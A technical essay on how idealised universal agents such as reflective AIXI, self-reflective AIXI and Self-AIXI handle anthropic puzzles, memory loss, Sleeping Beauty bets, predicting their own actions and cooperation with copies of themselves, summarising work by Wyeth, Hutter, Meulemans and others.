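Philosophers usually compare two principles for such cases. The *self-sampling assumption*, set out in Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your *reference class*, the group you count as relevantly like yourself. The *self-indication assumption*, as Neal puts it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers rather than few. In the incubator, self-sampling alone gives tails a probability of 1/2 in the dark and 2/3 after the black beard. Adding self-indication doubles the weight of the two-room world, which changes these probabilities to 1/3 and 1/2.

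The bit count agrees with self-sampling because the number of copies cancels out. In a world with 2⁵⁰ copies of the agent, there are 2⁵⁰ hypotheses "I am that copy", but each needs about 50 bits to specify the copy, so each has 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight. Together they weigh as much as a world with one copy. Because no valid location code may be the beginning of another, the weights of all the places in a world add up to at most the weight of the world's program.

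Self-indication can't hold in general for this prior. A program can create 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rooms using perhaps 30 extra bits. Multiplying its weight by the number of rooms would give 2⁹⁷⁰, and other programs would give still larger numbers. The total would be infinite, so we could not turn the weights into probabilities.

With only a few copies, however, the agreement with self-sampling depends on how many bits the programming language requires to specify a location. The table assumes that a program needs bits for a room only if there are two rooms to choose from. If every program instead has to specify room 1 or room 2, however the coin lands, a quarter of the weight goes to "tails, room 2", where nobody lives. If this hypothesis does not fit the agent's percepts, the other three are left with 1/3 each. Tails then has probability 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after the agent sees a black beard, the same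 as under self-indication.

### Where the agent departs from self-sampling

The universal prior favours places that are simple to specify, whereas self-sampling gives equal weight to every member of the reference class. In a building with a million numbered rooms, a typical room number takes about 20 bits to specify, while room 1 or room 524,288 (2¹⁹) might take 10. If all the rooms give their occupants the same percepts, the agent would then consider itself about a thousand times as likely to be in room 1 as in any particular typical room.

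*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) applies a universal prior to a similar question, in which a person, Freya, is copied. It assigns probabilities directly to her future observations, without describing a world. She should consider two possible futures about equally likely if they are equally long strings and neither has any algorithmic relation to what she has seen so far. If one continues a simple pattern in her past observations, it is more likely. So the usual rule of indifference between copies holds only in special cases, and the exact probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine.

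The 2018 post describes the agent's reference class as all the places that receive exactly its history, which is the narrowest class possible. Even a rock could qualify if some complicated function translated its scratches into the agent's percepts, but specifying that function would take so many bits that the agent would give the rock almost no weight.

This description fits the places the agent might now occupy, but not how it updates. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom applies self-sampling to *observer-moments*, brief time-segments of observers, and allows each moment its own reference class. For an observer who has just seen that his beard is black, Bostrom includes only moments with that same knowledge in the class. Such a moment exists whichever way the coin lands, so seeing the beard is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails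 stays at 1/2.

Reflective AIXI arrives at 2/3 because its prior gives weight to whole streams of percepts from the start. When the lights come on, the white-bearded man's stream no longer fits the observations, so the two-room world loses that stream's 25%. Bostrom's narrow reference class in effect reassigns that 25% to the black-bearded man. The agent therefore behaves as if its reference class contained every place a program could have read from, with simple places counting for more.

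The same accounting limits the *Doomsday argument*, which holds that we should expect humanity to end fairly soon, because a random human would be unlikely to live as early as we do if trillions were still to come. The post accepts the argument as valid under self-sampling, but predicts that the agent's detailed evidence about extinction risk will quickly outweigh it. The prior also limits the argument's force. A program can specify a person by counting births from the beginning, and the number of bits needed to write down that person's position doesn't depend on how many people come later. Beyond a certain point, adding more future people therefore doesn't increase the number of bits needed to locate the agent.

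### Eve and the serpent

Bostrom's book tests self-sampling with stories about Adam and Eve. In one, they know that they are the first two humans and that Eve is equally likely to be fertile or infertile. If she is fertile and they have sex, they will have billions of descendants, who will suffer. The serpent tells them not to worry, because if billions of people were to come after them, they would be extremely unlikely to find themselves among the first two, so Eve is almost certainly infertile.

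Let Eve be a reflective AIXI that has seen enough to know she is Eve. The programs for "Eve, fertile" and "Eve, infertile" each describe the garden, Eve's place in it and one bit for her fertility. They have the same length, so each has probability 1/2. If sex is worth +1 and creating the descendants is worth −10, the expected payoff of sex is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−9) = −4, so Eve abstains. (Rewards in the theory lie between 0 and 1, but shifting and rescaling the payoffs changes no decision.) The serpent's argument fails because specifying Eve's place takes the same number of bits whether or not billions of people come after her.

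According to the post, the other stories in this group fail similarly. In one, Adam resolves to have children unless a wounded deer walks past his cave, and self-sampling leads him to expect the deer. But specifying Adam's place takes the same number of bits with or without the deer, so reflective AIXI in his position would have no reason to expect it.

### Two decisions that are each consistent

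The result changes if the descendants can't tell themselves apart from Eve. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ of them, and each faces the same choice after exactly the same history. A descendant loses 10 whatever they choose, and sex is still worth +1. Having sex is therefore better than refusing by 1 for a descendant or an infertile Eve, and worse by 9 for a fertile Eve.

We can measure the weights relative to "Eve, fertile". Both hypotheses about Eve then have weight 1. Let D be the combined weight of all the descendants. Having sex is the better choice if D + 1 − 9 is above zero, so if D is greater than 8. (The post has 9 instead of 8 because of a small slip in one payoff, which hardly affects the rest.)

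D depends on what Eve does, because the descendants exist only if she has sex. She runs the same policy as everyone else. If that policy chooses sex, a program that contains descendants can run it for Eve unchanged. If it refuses, the program needs an extra instruction that overrides her choice. Let S be the length of this instruction in bits.

Suppose a descendant's place takes 24 more bits to specify than Eve's, and S is 10. These numbers are illustrative.

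| Oracle's answer | D | Probability of being Eve | Expected gain from sex over refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have sex | 596 | 0.3% | +0.98 |
| Refuse | 0.6 | 77% | −2.9 |

If the oracle's answer makes everyone have sex, the agent is almost certainly a descendant, so the harm has already happened and it may as well have sex. If the answer makes everyone refuse, the agent is probably Eve, and having sex would risk causing the harm. Both answers are correct given the beliefs they produce, so a reflective oracle may return either one. The oracle may also randomise. If everyone has sex with a probability of about 1.2%, D is exactly 8 and the two choices are tied.

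The choice of oracle also selects among equilibria in ordinary games, but here it affects both the agent's beliefs about who it is and its expectations of others.

Only one decision is consistent when the location description lengths are more extreme. When specifying a descendant's location takes over 30 bits more than specifying Eve's, D stays below 8 even if the policy is to have sex, so everyone refuses. When those extra bits plus S total less than 30, D is above 8 even if the policy is to refuse, so everyone has sex. The calculation also assumes that a program about a descendant outputs something different from the shared history when Eve refuses and the descendant never exists. If the program hangs instead, completion lets the oracle supply its percepts, which could match the history and keep D large.

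### The side effect that the agent ignores

The agent's expected payoff in this example is about −2.3 when the oracle's answer is to refuse and about −9 when the answer is to have sex. An agent that could choose the policy for everyone would choose to refuse, because this makes the worlds with suffering descendants 2¹⁰ times less likely under its prior.

Reflective AIXI ignores this effect. Its action rule compares actions using weights that its history and the oracle's answers have already fixed, and counts only what each action causes from then on. According to the post, a decision also changes how many bits it takes to describe various worlds, and ignoring this makes several consistent decisions possible.

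A commenter who is writing a doctoral thesis on related questions doubted this whole line of reasoning, arguing that the agent's prior includes no penalty for the complexity of the agent's own counterfactual actions. The commenter expected the case of other agents in the environment to be much more complicated than the post implies, and probably to depend on the choice of oracle.

The objection is right about the agent's own action, which is an input to the environment and so adds nothing to the program's length. But a descendant's hypothesis must simulate Eve as part of the descendant's past, and the S bits in the example are needed to override her. The argument therefore still applies to those bits, although nobody has calculated S or shown that the shortest program has this form.

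### Memory loss

Every calculation so far has let the agent keep its full history. Orseau and Ring note in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. The formalism has no operation that erases part of a history, and the post offered 500 dollars for a way to represent amnesia with a reflective AIXI.

One commenter proposed a construction that stays within the existing class of environments:

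1. Run the agent until the moment of memory loss.
2. Start a new copy whose history is the altered one.
3. Run this copy in the agent's place for the rest of the world's existence, and add up its rewards.
4. Give the total to the original agent and end its interaction with the world.

An oracle machine can run the agent's policy, so it can carry out all four steps. The copy gives some weight to environments of this kind, so it can suspect that someone has tampered with its memory. Step 4 has to transfer rewards because reflective AIXI values only the rewards in its own stream of percepts. Without the transfer, it would treat a successor with different memories as just another agent.

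### Sleeping Beauty

The standard puzzle about amnesia is *Sleeping Beauty*. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the days apart. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3.

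The commenter who proposed the construction counted bits as in the incubator, with one bit for the coin and, on tails, another for the day. This gives heads a probability of 1/2, and tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday 1/4 each.

A second commenter expected weights closer to 0.49 for Monday with heads, 0.49 for Monday with tails and 0.02 for Tuesday. If Beauty has seen a lot of the world, the shortest program that fits her history is probably a simulation of physics plus a "bridging law", a rule that translates events in the simulation into her percepts. The same bridging law works for Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the two Mondays have about equal weight. Tuesday needs a longer rule that skips the gap in her memory. A weight of 0.02 corresponds to a rule between 4 and 5 bits longer.

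The first commenter replied that the bridging law could search the simulated universe for anything that encodes Beauty's memories and then read off what comes next. Beauty has the same memories on Tuesday as on Monday, so on this view the law would need no extra bits to locate Tuesday.

But if Tuesday takes no extra bits to specify and the two Mondays are equally likely, all three cases have probability 1/3, as thirders say. The search must choose at random among however many matches it finds to give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A rule that always takes the first match gives all the weight to the two Mondays. The mixture contains all of these rules, and Beauty's beliefs depend on their relative lengths, which nobody has worked out.

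### Bets that guarantee a loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, even though together they guarantee a loss. The post's author was worried about a Dutch book that works against halfers who judge an action only by what it causes, as reflective AIXI does. In the table, ε is a small bonus that makes each bet attractive.

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
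| Offered on Sunday | −15 + 2ε | +15 + ε |
| Offered at each awakening | +10 + ε | −10 + ε |
| Total if Beauty accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

Beauty wakes twice on tails, so the bet at each awakening then loses about 20 in total.

The first commenter initially thought that reflective AIXI avoids this loss, but changed their mind after recalculating. Under the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 assignment, Beauty wins the awakening bet with probability 1/2 and loses it with probability 1/2, so accepting gains her ε on average. Her choice doesn't affect what the copy with the same memories does on the other day, so she accepts regardless of what she expects the copy to do. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because she would be better off if neither accepted.

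The commenter added that the agent would at least turn down the Sunday bet, since it can foresee the outcome. The post's author replied that refusing on Sunday helps only if the later bets depend on accepting the first one. If the experimenters offer them anyway, the agent expects to lose about 5 on them, and taking the Sunday bet improves that result by 1.5ε. The agent therefore accepts every bet. The post's author considered the question solved and offered to pay the 500 dollars.

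The 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 assignment does not protect the agent from a guaranteed loss. At these odds it refuses the awakening bet, because it expects to lose 0.2. But if a bookmaker reduces the loss on tails from 10 to 9.6 per awakening, the agent accepts, and ends up losing about 5 on heads and about 4.2 on tails. The same method works for any probability of heads above 1/3. It would fail if the three cases had equal weight, because heads would then have probability exactly 1/3, and the agent would demand to win at least twice as much on heads as it risks at each awakening on tails.

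A halfer can also avoid this loss by treating their own action as evidence about the copy, since they would then expect to lose 20 on tails and refuse the awakening bet. But Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant of the puzzle in which agents who reason this way accept a guaranteed loss, and argues that this happens to both halfers and thirders.

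### Scrambled memories and concern for a successor

The post's author still felt something was wrong with the construction. Suppose an agent has a long memory and someone accidentally scrambles it with a magnet. An intuitive explanation would describe the world and the accident, but the construction needs a program that starts the copy with the exact scrambled memory, which could take far more bits.

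The commenter replied that many past agents could have the same memory after tampering, so the hypothesis can begin with whichever of them is simplest to describe. As the agent learns more about its real past, the hypothesis needs a longer description again. A memory of truly random bits still needs a long description, as random data always do for a predictor of this kind.

It is also unclear why the agent would believe that it will receive its successor's rewards. On Monday it may foresee that the experimenters will overwrite its memory, but its history does not determine what its own stream of percepts will contain afterwards. The environment that transfers the rewards is only one hypothesis among many. The commenter suggested that the agent might come to favour this hypothesis if it had lost its memory before or had observed other agents losing theirs.

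Another commenter noted that Sleeping Beauty is a poor test of this, because an agent that treats memory loss as death might place much the same bets. Accepting the bet gains ε on average at each awakening, whether or not Beauty cares about the other day. A better test would be whether the agent pays 1 on Monday so that its successor gets 5 on Tuesday. The agent would pay if it expected to receive the 5, and keep the 1 if it expected nothing after the memory loss.

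## Extending the prior to the agent's own actions

Reflective AIXI takes its actions as inputs and never predicts them. When it looks ahead, it assumes it will carry out the best action at every later step. If its body sometimes does something else, none of its hypotheses can represent this.

### The radiation-damaged robot

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem using a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander. Some rooms contain enough radiation to flip bits in the robot's computer and make it misbehave.

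In a version with invented numbers, working outside the room gives a reward of 0.5. Inside, lifting a piece of debris gives 1 and dropping it gives 0, and the radiation makes the robot drop the debris 80% of the time, whatever action it chose. If the history records what the arm did, reflective AIXI correctly learns these rewards. It plans to lift, so it values the room at 1 and goes in every time, although its average reward there is only 0.2. Dropping debris never changes this estimate, because no hypothesis predicts whether the robot will lift or drop. It keeps going back, planning, in Wyeth's words, to "just behave properly" this time.

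Wyeth and Hutter had earlier devised a patched agent, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step it recomputes its past decisions and uses them as its action history. The hardened robot's history then contains a decision to lift followed by a dropped piece, and it can learn this sequence as a fact about its environment.

A more direct remedy is to predict the agent's actions too, with one prior over the whole history of actions and percepts. After the robot has dropped enough pieces, the predictor gives an 80% probability that it will drop the debris. Entering is then worth 0.2, so the robot stays outside.

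### Why this can fail without an oracle

In May 2025, Wyeth and Hutter analysed the simplest agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It applies ordinary Solomonoff induction to the full sequence of actions and percepts. It forecasts each percept by conditioning on all earlier actions and percepts, including its own latest action, and plans with these forecasts.

The usual error bound requires some hypothesis in the class to be the source of the data. Joint AIXI produces half of its data, and no program in its class computes its policy, so the bound does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their example, the reward equals the agent's action, which is 0 or 1. A 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane implies that for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct reward does not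 converge to 1, so the product of these probabilities over all cycles tends to zero. Hutter's original mixture, which takes actions as inputs, keeps this product above a fixed positive constant for every sequence of actions.

A hypothesis that predicts actions well can spoil the forecasts of percepts. For example, suppose hypothesis A treats the actions as coin flips and predicts every reward correctly, while hypothesis B predicts every action correctly but, before each reward, gives probability 0.4 to the data stopping. Each cycle multiplies the probability A assigns to the data by 0.5 and the probability B assigns by 0.6, so after 50 cycles B's weight relative to A's has grown by a factor of about 9,000. A third hypothesis that combined B's forecasts of actions with A's forecasts of rewards would beat both, but the class does not always contain it, because it needs B's conditional probabilities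 for the actions, which a program may be unable to approximate from below.

Normalising helps in this example because B gives no probability to the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised joint mixture learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to random environments, but that question is open, as is whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself.

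### How the oracle restores the guarantee

Let ξ now be the reflective mixture over all oracle machines that generate whole histories. Wyeth defines *self-reflective AIXI* as the agent that, after history h, takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward from now on, under ξ, given h and then a.

The expectation also covers the agent's later actions, which ξ predicts in the same way as percepts. The agent chooses only its current action.

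Since ξ is in its own class, an oracle machine can estimate Q to any precision and choose between actions with reflective AIXI's oracle-computable rule, so the agent's policy is an oracle machine. The policy and any environment in the reflective class together form an oracle machine that generates the whole history, and ξ gives that machine positive weight. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies to the actions too, so the agent learns to predict its own actions as well as its percepts on the histories it encounters.

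One could instead keep two separate mixtures, ζ over policies to predict actions and ψ over environments to predict percepts. Write ψζ(h) for the product of their forecasts along the history h. Wyeth shows that ξ and ψζ agree up to a constant factor:

1. An oracle machine can use ζ whenever an action is due and ψ whenever a percept is due. This machine is one of ξ's hypotheses, with some weight c, so ξ(h) ≥ c · ψζ(h).
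2. The forecasts that ξ makes for percepts form an environment in the reflective class, to which ψ gives some weight w. Its forecasts for actions form a policy, to which ζ gives some weight ω. Multiplying the two bounds gives ψζ(h) ≥ w · ω · ξ(h).

If c is 2⁻²⁰ and w and ω are each 2⁻¹⁵, the evidence can favour ξ over ψζ by at most 30 bits, and ψζ over ξ by at most 20 bits, no matter how long the history is. Wyeth concludes that an agent with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is not.

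Step 2 breaks down in the ordinary class, because the conditional forecasts of the ordinary mixture are not themselves in that class. With the oracle, the two steps also rule out the failure of joint AIXI, although Wyeth does not spell this out. Split ξ(h) into A · E, where A is the product of its probabilities for the actions and E the product for the percepts. Step 1 gives A · E ≥ c · ψζ(h), and the part of ζ in ψζ(h) is at least ω · A. Cancelling A leaves

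E ≥ c · ω · (probability that ψ gives to the percepts).

So the joint mixture's percept forecasts dominate every environment in the reflective class for every sequence of actions, including one that an adversary chose.

### Kinds of corruption

If radiation alters the robot's actions in a way that an oracle machine can simulate, the true source of the history is still in the class. Wyeth argues that if the corruption also gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, the estimates of Q converge to the correct values for all actions, because the agent keeps seeing what each one leads to.

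Wyeth describes two kinds of situation in which it is sensible to choose the action with the highest Q. In the first, the agent's choice has no effect on what happens, so every choice is equally good. In the second, the agent's body is noisy, and each of the other actions has the same small probability of replacing the chosen one. The chosen action is still the most likely to be carried out, so the agent should choose the best one.

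The rule fails if the robot's wires are crossed, so that choosing left always moves it right and vice versa. When moving left is better, self-reflective AIXI chooses left and moves right every time. It may predict this perfectly, but it values each action as if choosing the action made it happen. Hardened AIXI would learn to choose right. Wyeth accepts this result, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action we want if we have control.

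An agent that learns its own behaviour well faces another difficulty. It becomes almost certain of its next action but still has to evaluate the alternatives, which means conditioning on events it considers nearly impossible. This never requires dividing by zero, because ξ gives every finite history positive probability, but Wyeth leaves open what the agent expects to happen after such an unlikely action.

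### Sink or swim

An example by the forum user Diffractor shows that these expectations can matter a great deal. An agent wants to get from one island to another, but would much rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, though once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose staying is worth 0.6, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If Reflective AIXI knows this, it plans to jump and swim. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own behaviour. If it gives itself a 50% chance of swimming after a jump, it values jumping at 0.5 and stays ashore. Once in the water, it would compare swimming with sinking and choose swimming with certainty, but it never finds this out because it never jumps.

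Reflective AIXI trusts its later actions, so the swimmer gets across but the robot goes back into the radioactive room. Self-reflective AIXI distrusts its later actions, which keeps the robot out but can leave the swimmer stranded. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind is inherent.

### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth looked for a condition under which self-reflective AIXI does nearly as well as an agent that plans every step. Let μ be the true environment, which the theorem takes to be deterministic, and let π be the agent's own policy. Write μπ for the distribution over histories that π produces in μ. The theorem claims that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if

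ξ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) · μπ(h) for every history h,

then π is within ε of optimal in μ. So an agent that starts out nearly certain of the truth about its environment and about itself would be nearly optimal.

The idea behind the theorem is sound. Suppose the agent correctly evaluates every action, assuming that π takes over afterwards, and π always picks the best one. Then changing a single action can't improve π, and with discounted rewards this means π is optimal. According to the theorem, π is still approximately optimal if the agent's beliefs are slightly off.

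Wyeth needs to show that ξ does not undervalue any first action by much. Let T be the number of cycles after which less than a share ε of the discount weight remains. His first lemma states that ξ values each action at no less than its optimal value minus (ε + T · δ). With a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, T is 44, so δ = 0.0001 would add only 0.0044 to the error. The lemma's proof works forward one cycle at a time, replacing the value of continuing with the maximum over the next actions, which adds at most δ to the error in each cycle.

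This replacement is the mistake, because the maximum includes actions that π never takes. After such an action, μπ(h) is zero, so the theorem's assumption does not constrain ξ, and the agent's forecasts depend entirely on the small remaining part of its beliefs. Those forecasts can be far too pessimistic. Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is "currently broken" for this reason and that he does not think it is true as stated.

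The swimmer shows that his doubt is justified. Suppose the agent knows its environment and gives weight 0.999 to μπ. It gives the other 0.001 to the hypothesis that it jumps half the time and then drowns nine times out of ten. (Spreading a much smaller weight over all other oracle machines would barely change the figures.) The oracle can then make either of these policies consistent:

| Policy | Forecast after a jump | Value of jumping | Value of staying | Best choice |
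|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, but swim if ever in the water | drowns with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | stay |
| Jump and swim | swims almost certainly | almost 1 | 0.6 | jump |

If the policy is to stay, μπ assigns probability zero to jumping. A jump would therefore rule out μπ, however much weight it had, and leave only the hypothesis under which the agent usually drowns. Increasing 0.999 to any higher number below 1 doesn't change this, so the agent remains at least 0.4 below optimal for every δ.

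If the policy is to jump, the same prior makes the agent confident that it will swim. The agent is in effect playing a coordination game with its later self, and the oracle selects the equilibrium. Wyeth suggests that "cooperative" oracles, chosen for their good outcomes, might repair the theorem. Here, such an oracle would have to select the policy of jumping.

Another claim of the theorem was that the agent stays near-optimal forever if it never faces a tie and discounts geometrically. Ties matter because the agent breaks them at random. If it flips a fair coin, μπ loses half its weight relative to any hypothesis that happened to predict the result. Enough such losses could destroy the agent's trust in itself. Wyeth also finds it clumsy to create self-trust by raising the weight of one hypothesis, and would rather build it in through logical statements.

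### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that plans one step ahead. It keeps the two mixtures ζ and ψ separate, updating ζ only on actions and ψ only on percepts. It then takes the action that would have the highest value if ζ chose all later actions.

Self-AIXI is meant to model a common method in reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for good moves and trains a neural network to predict the outcome of the search. The next search starts from the network's predictions, so it can find better moves with the same amount of computation. Similarly, Self-AIXI's actions improve on those ζ predicted, ζ learns to predict the improved actions, and the next action improves on those predictions.

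Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, assuming that the agent's policy belongs to the class over which ζ mixes, but they gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues gave one in their paper on the grain of truth problem, taking ζ to be the kind of dominant mixture over policies that they use for repeated games. If the environments share the same typed oracle, an oracle machine can compute Self-AIXI's policy by the same argument as for reflective AIXI, so the policy belongs to the class over which ζ mixes.

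Wyeth and colleagues also found that one of the 2023 paper's formulas for the action value does not update ζ on the action being considered. Taken literally, this formula makes Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist that looks one step ahead. They think this was unintended, because the rest of the paper treats the action as evidence.

Convergence to AIXI also depends on an assumption that Catt and colleagues call "reasonable off-policy". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (November 2025), gives a version for agents with a joint prior. The agent's shortfall at a history is the best achievable value minus the value it expects from its own predicted behaviour. The condition requires that, on average, the worst shortfall after any single action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where α is less than 1/γ − 1 and γ is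 the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the ratio must be below about 1.11.

The swimmer violates this condition if it gets the same choice every cycle and expects to drown nine times out of ten. Its shortfall is about 0.4 after staying, because it could still jump and swim in the next cycle, and 0.9 after jumping. The ratio is more than 2, and it does not shrink because the agent never jumps. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing, without ever having jumped, that one would swim. Wyeth and colleagues know of no pair of policy and environment classes that meets the condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that universal mixtures do not meet it.

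### A prior over universes

Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on joint prediction of actions and percepts. They call a probability distribution over whole histories, covering the agent, its environment and any other agents, a *universe*. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has a prior over universes and updates it on its own actions and percepts. The mixture over universes, ρ, gives the agent a *self-model*, which forecasts its next action, and an environment model, which forecasts the next percept given that action.

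They define agents that use these models in different ways. The one-step planner follows the same rule as self-reflective AIXI. The *k-step planner* optimises the current action and the next k − 1 actions, and uses the self-model to predict the actions after that. The *embedded best response* optimises all later actions and does not use the self-model. It still differs from reflective AIXI because its own action can change its beliefs about which universe it is in. This can change its forecast of the percept even if the action does not cause that percept.

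A two-step planner would solve the swimmer's problem, because it evaluates a jump on the assumption that it will then choose the better action. For the same reason, it would send the robot back into the radioactive room. Each further step of planning adds another step at which the agent assumes it is in control. Meulemans and colleagues claim that agents whose k grows without limit approach an approximate equilibrium without the off-policy condition. But for any fixed stretch of time, such agents eventually stop allowing for corruption of their later actions within it.

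The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that if ρ dominates the true universe, all these agents learn to predict. This assumption is harder to check than for an ordinary environment, because the true universe contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues note that changing the agent's prior can change its policy, and therefore the universe that the prior has to dominate.

A prior over universes can treat the agent's policy and its environment as related. If the weight of every universe is the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment, the beliefs are *decoupled*, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent then behaves exactly like one with separate mixtures. Otherwise, the beliefs are *coupled*. For a universe λ with policy π and environment ν, they measure the *degree of functional similarity* as

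S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ].

Suppose each of two players either always cooperates or always defects. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the other player being a copy of the agent and 1/2 to an independent draw, with both types equally likely. The universe where both cooperate has weight 3/8, while the product of the separate weights is 1/4, so S is about 0.58 bits. The universe where the agent cooperates and the other defects has weight 1/8, so S is −1 bit. The bound on total prediction loss falls from 2 bits to 1.4 when both cooperate, but rises to 3 bits when they differ. Averaged over the agent's own prior, coupled beliefs never predict worse than decoupled beliefs with the same separate weights. This average assumes that the prior is right about how often agents resemble each other.

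### Cooperation between similar agents

Coupled beliefs can change what agents do in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, the players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Reflective AIXI defects against a known copy of itself because it holds the copy's action fixed. An embedded agent counts its own cooperation as evidence that the copy is cooperating.

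The embedded agents in the main example play the game repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know at first that they are identical. Each gives prior probability α to the other player having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 if the other is independent, whatever the other does. So an agent cooperates exactly when it considers a copy more likely than an independent player.

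Let m be the prior probability that a policy has defected in every round so far, given that the opponent has also defected. After a run of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight α · m, since only one policy has to fit. The independent hypothesis has weight (1 − α) · m², since two policies have to fit. The agents start to cooperate once α > (1 − α) · m. With α = 0.1, this happens when m drops below 1/9. Mutual cooperation then makes the independent hypothesis even less likely, so they keep cooperating. But if the policy that always defects has a prior weight of 0.2, m never drops below 0.2 and the agents defect forever.

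Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. This is true for any particular pair of different agents. If each agent takes 100 bits to describe, two copies have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and two specified different agents have about 2⁻²⁰⁰. But there may be about 2¹⁰⁰ possible different partners, so their combined weight can be as large as the copy's. The value of α then depends on how many bits the universal machine needs to specify "a copy" rather than "another agent". Meulemans and colleagues also claim that a Solomonoff-style prior over universes is always coupled, but even then α may be too small for cooperation.

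They define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* to describe where such agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own forecasts, and those forecasts match everything that actually happens. They claim that, in repeated games, embedded best-response agents whose beliefs dominate the true universe approach such an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma qualifies if each player believes that the other would defect if it defected. Since neither player defects, neither sees evidence against this belief. If each believed instead that the other would cooperate regardless, defecting would yield 3 instead of 2, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

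The definition excludes almost nothing when agents also have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues state that any set of deterministic policies in any environment is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs, because an agent can believe, as with a dogmatic prior, that every deviation brings disaster.

In this more general setting, an agent with separate mixtures can also learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues give probability α to an environment that returns the agent's own action as the opponent's action, and the threshold for cooperation is the same as before. Such an agent cooperates because it believes that its action causes the other's. They consider a large α harder to justify here, since the copying environment is ad hoc, while a universe with two identical agents is simple. However, a universal prior might not favour the universe with identical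 agents, because a program that returns its latest input is extremely short. Embedded and decoupled agents then differ only in how much prior weight they give to hypotheses that make the same predictions, as we would expect if joint and separate priors differ only by a constant factor.

### The reflective universal inductor

These results apply to a wide class of universes only if that class contains the agents that reason about it. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a class in two ways. The first, which Wyeth also uses, takes all universes that machines with access to a reflective oracle can generate. The second uses a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*.

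Unlike a reflective oracle, which answers queries about any machine, the new oracle answers queries only about the predictor's forecasts. Each query (x, b, p) is whether, under a universal mixture ρ, the next bit after x is b with probability greater than p. The mixture covers machines that may consult the same oracle, so the oracle's answers and ρ must be consistent with each other. Meulemans and colleagues claim to prove that such an oracle exists.

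The construction restricts machines to writing their output one bit at a time. Before each bit, a machine must fix a maximum number of oracle queries without consulting the oracle. It then makes at most that many queries and writes the bit.

The advantage of the new oracle is that machines that loop do not affect the mixture's forecasts arbitrarily. It leaves out their missing probability, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does, instead of filling it in. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not significant for prediction if the true universe always produces a next bit, because the convergence theorem and the loss bound hold for both constructions.

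The new oracle has two drawbacks. It answers questions about a single mixture, so all agents that use it must have the same prior, while agents with a reflective oracle can each have their own. The limit on queries also rules out optimal planning over an infinite horizon, so these agents can only be k-step planners. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two oracles to future work.
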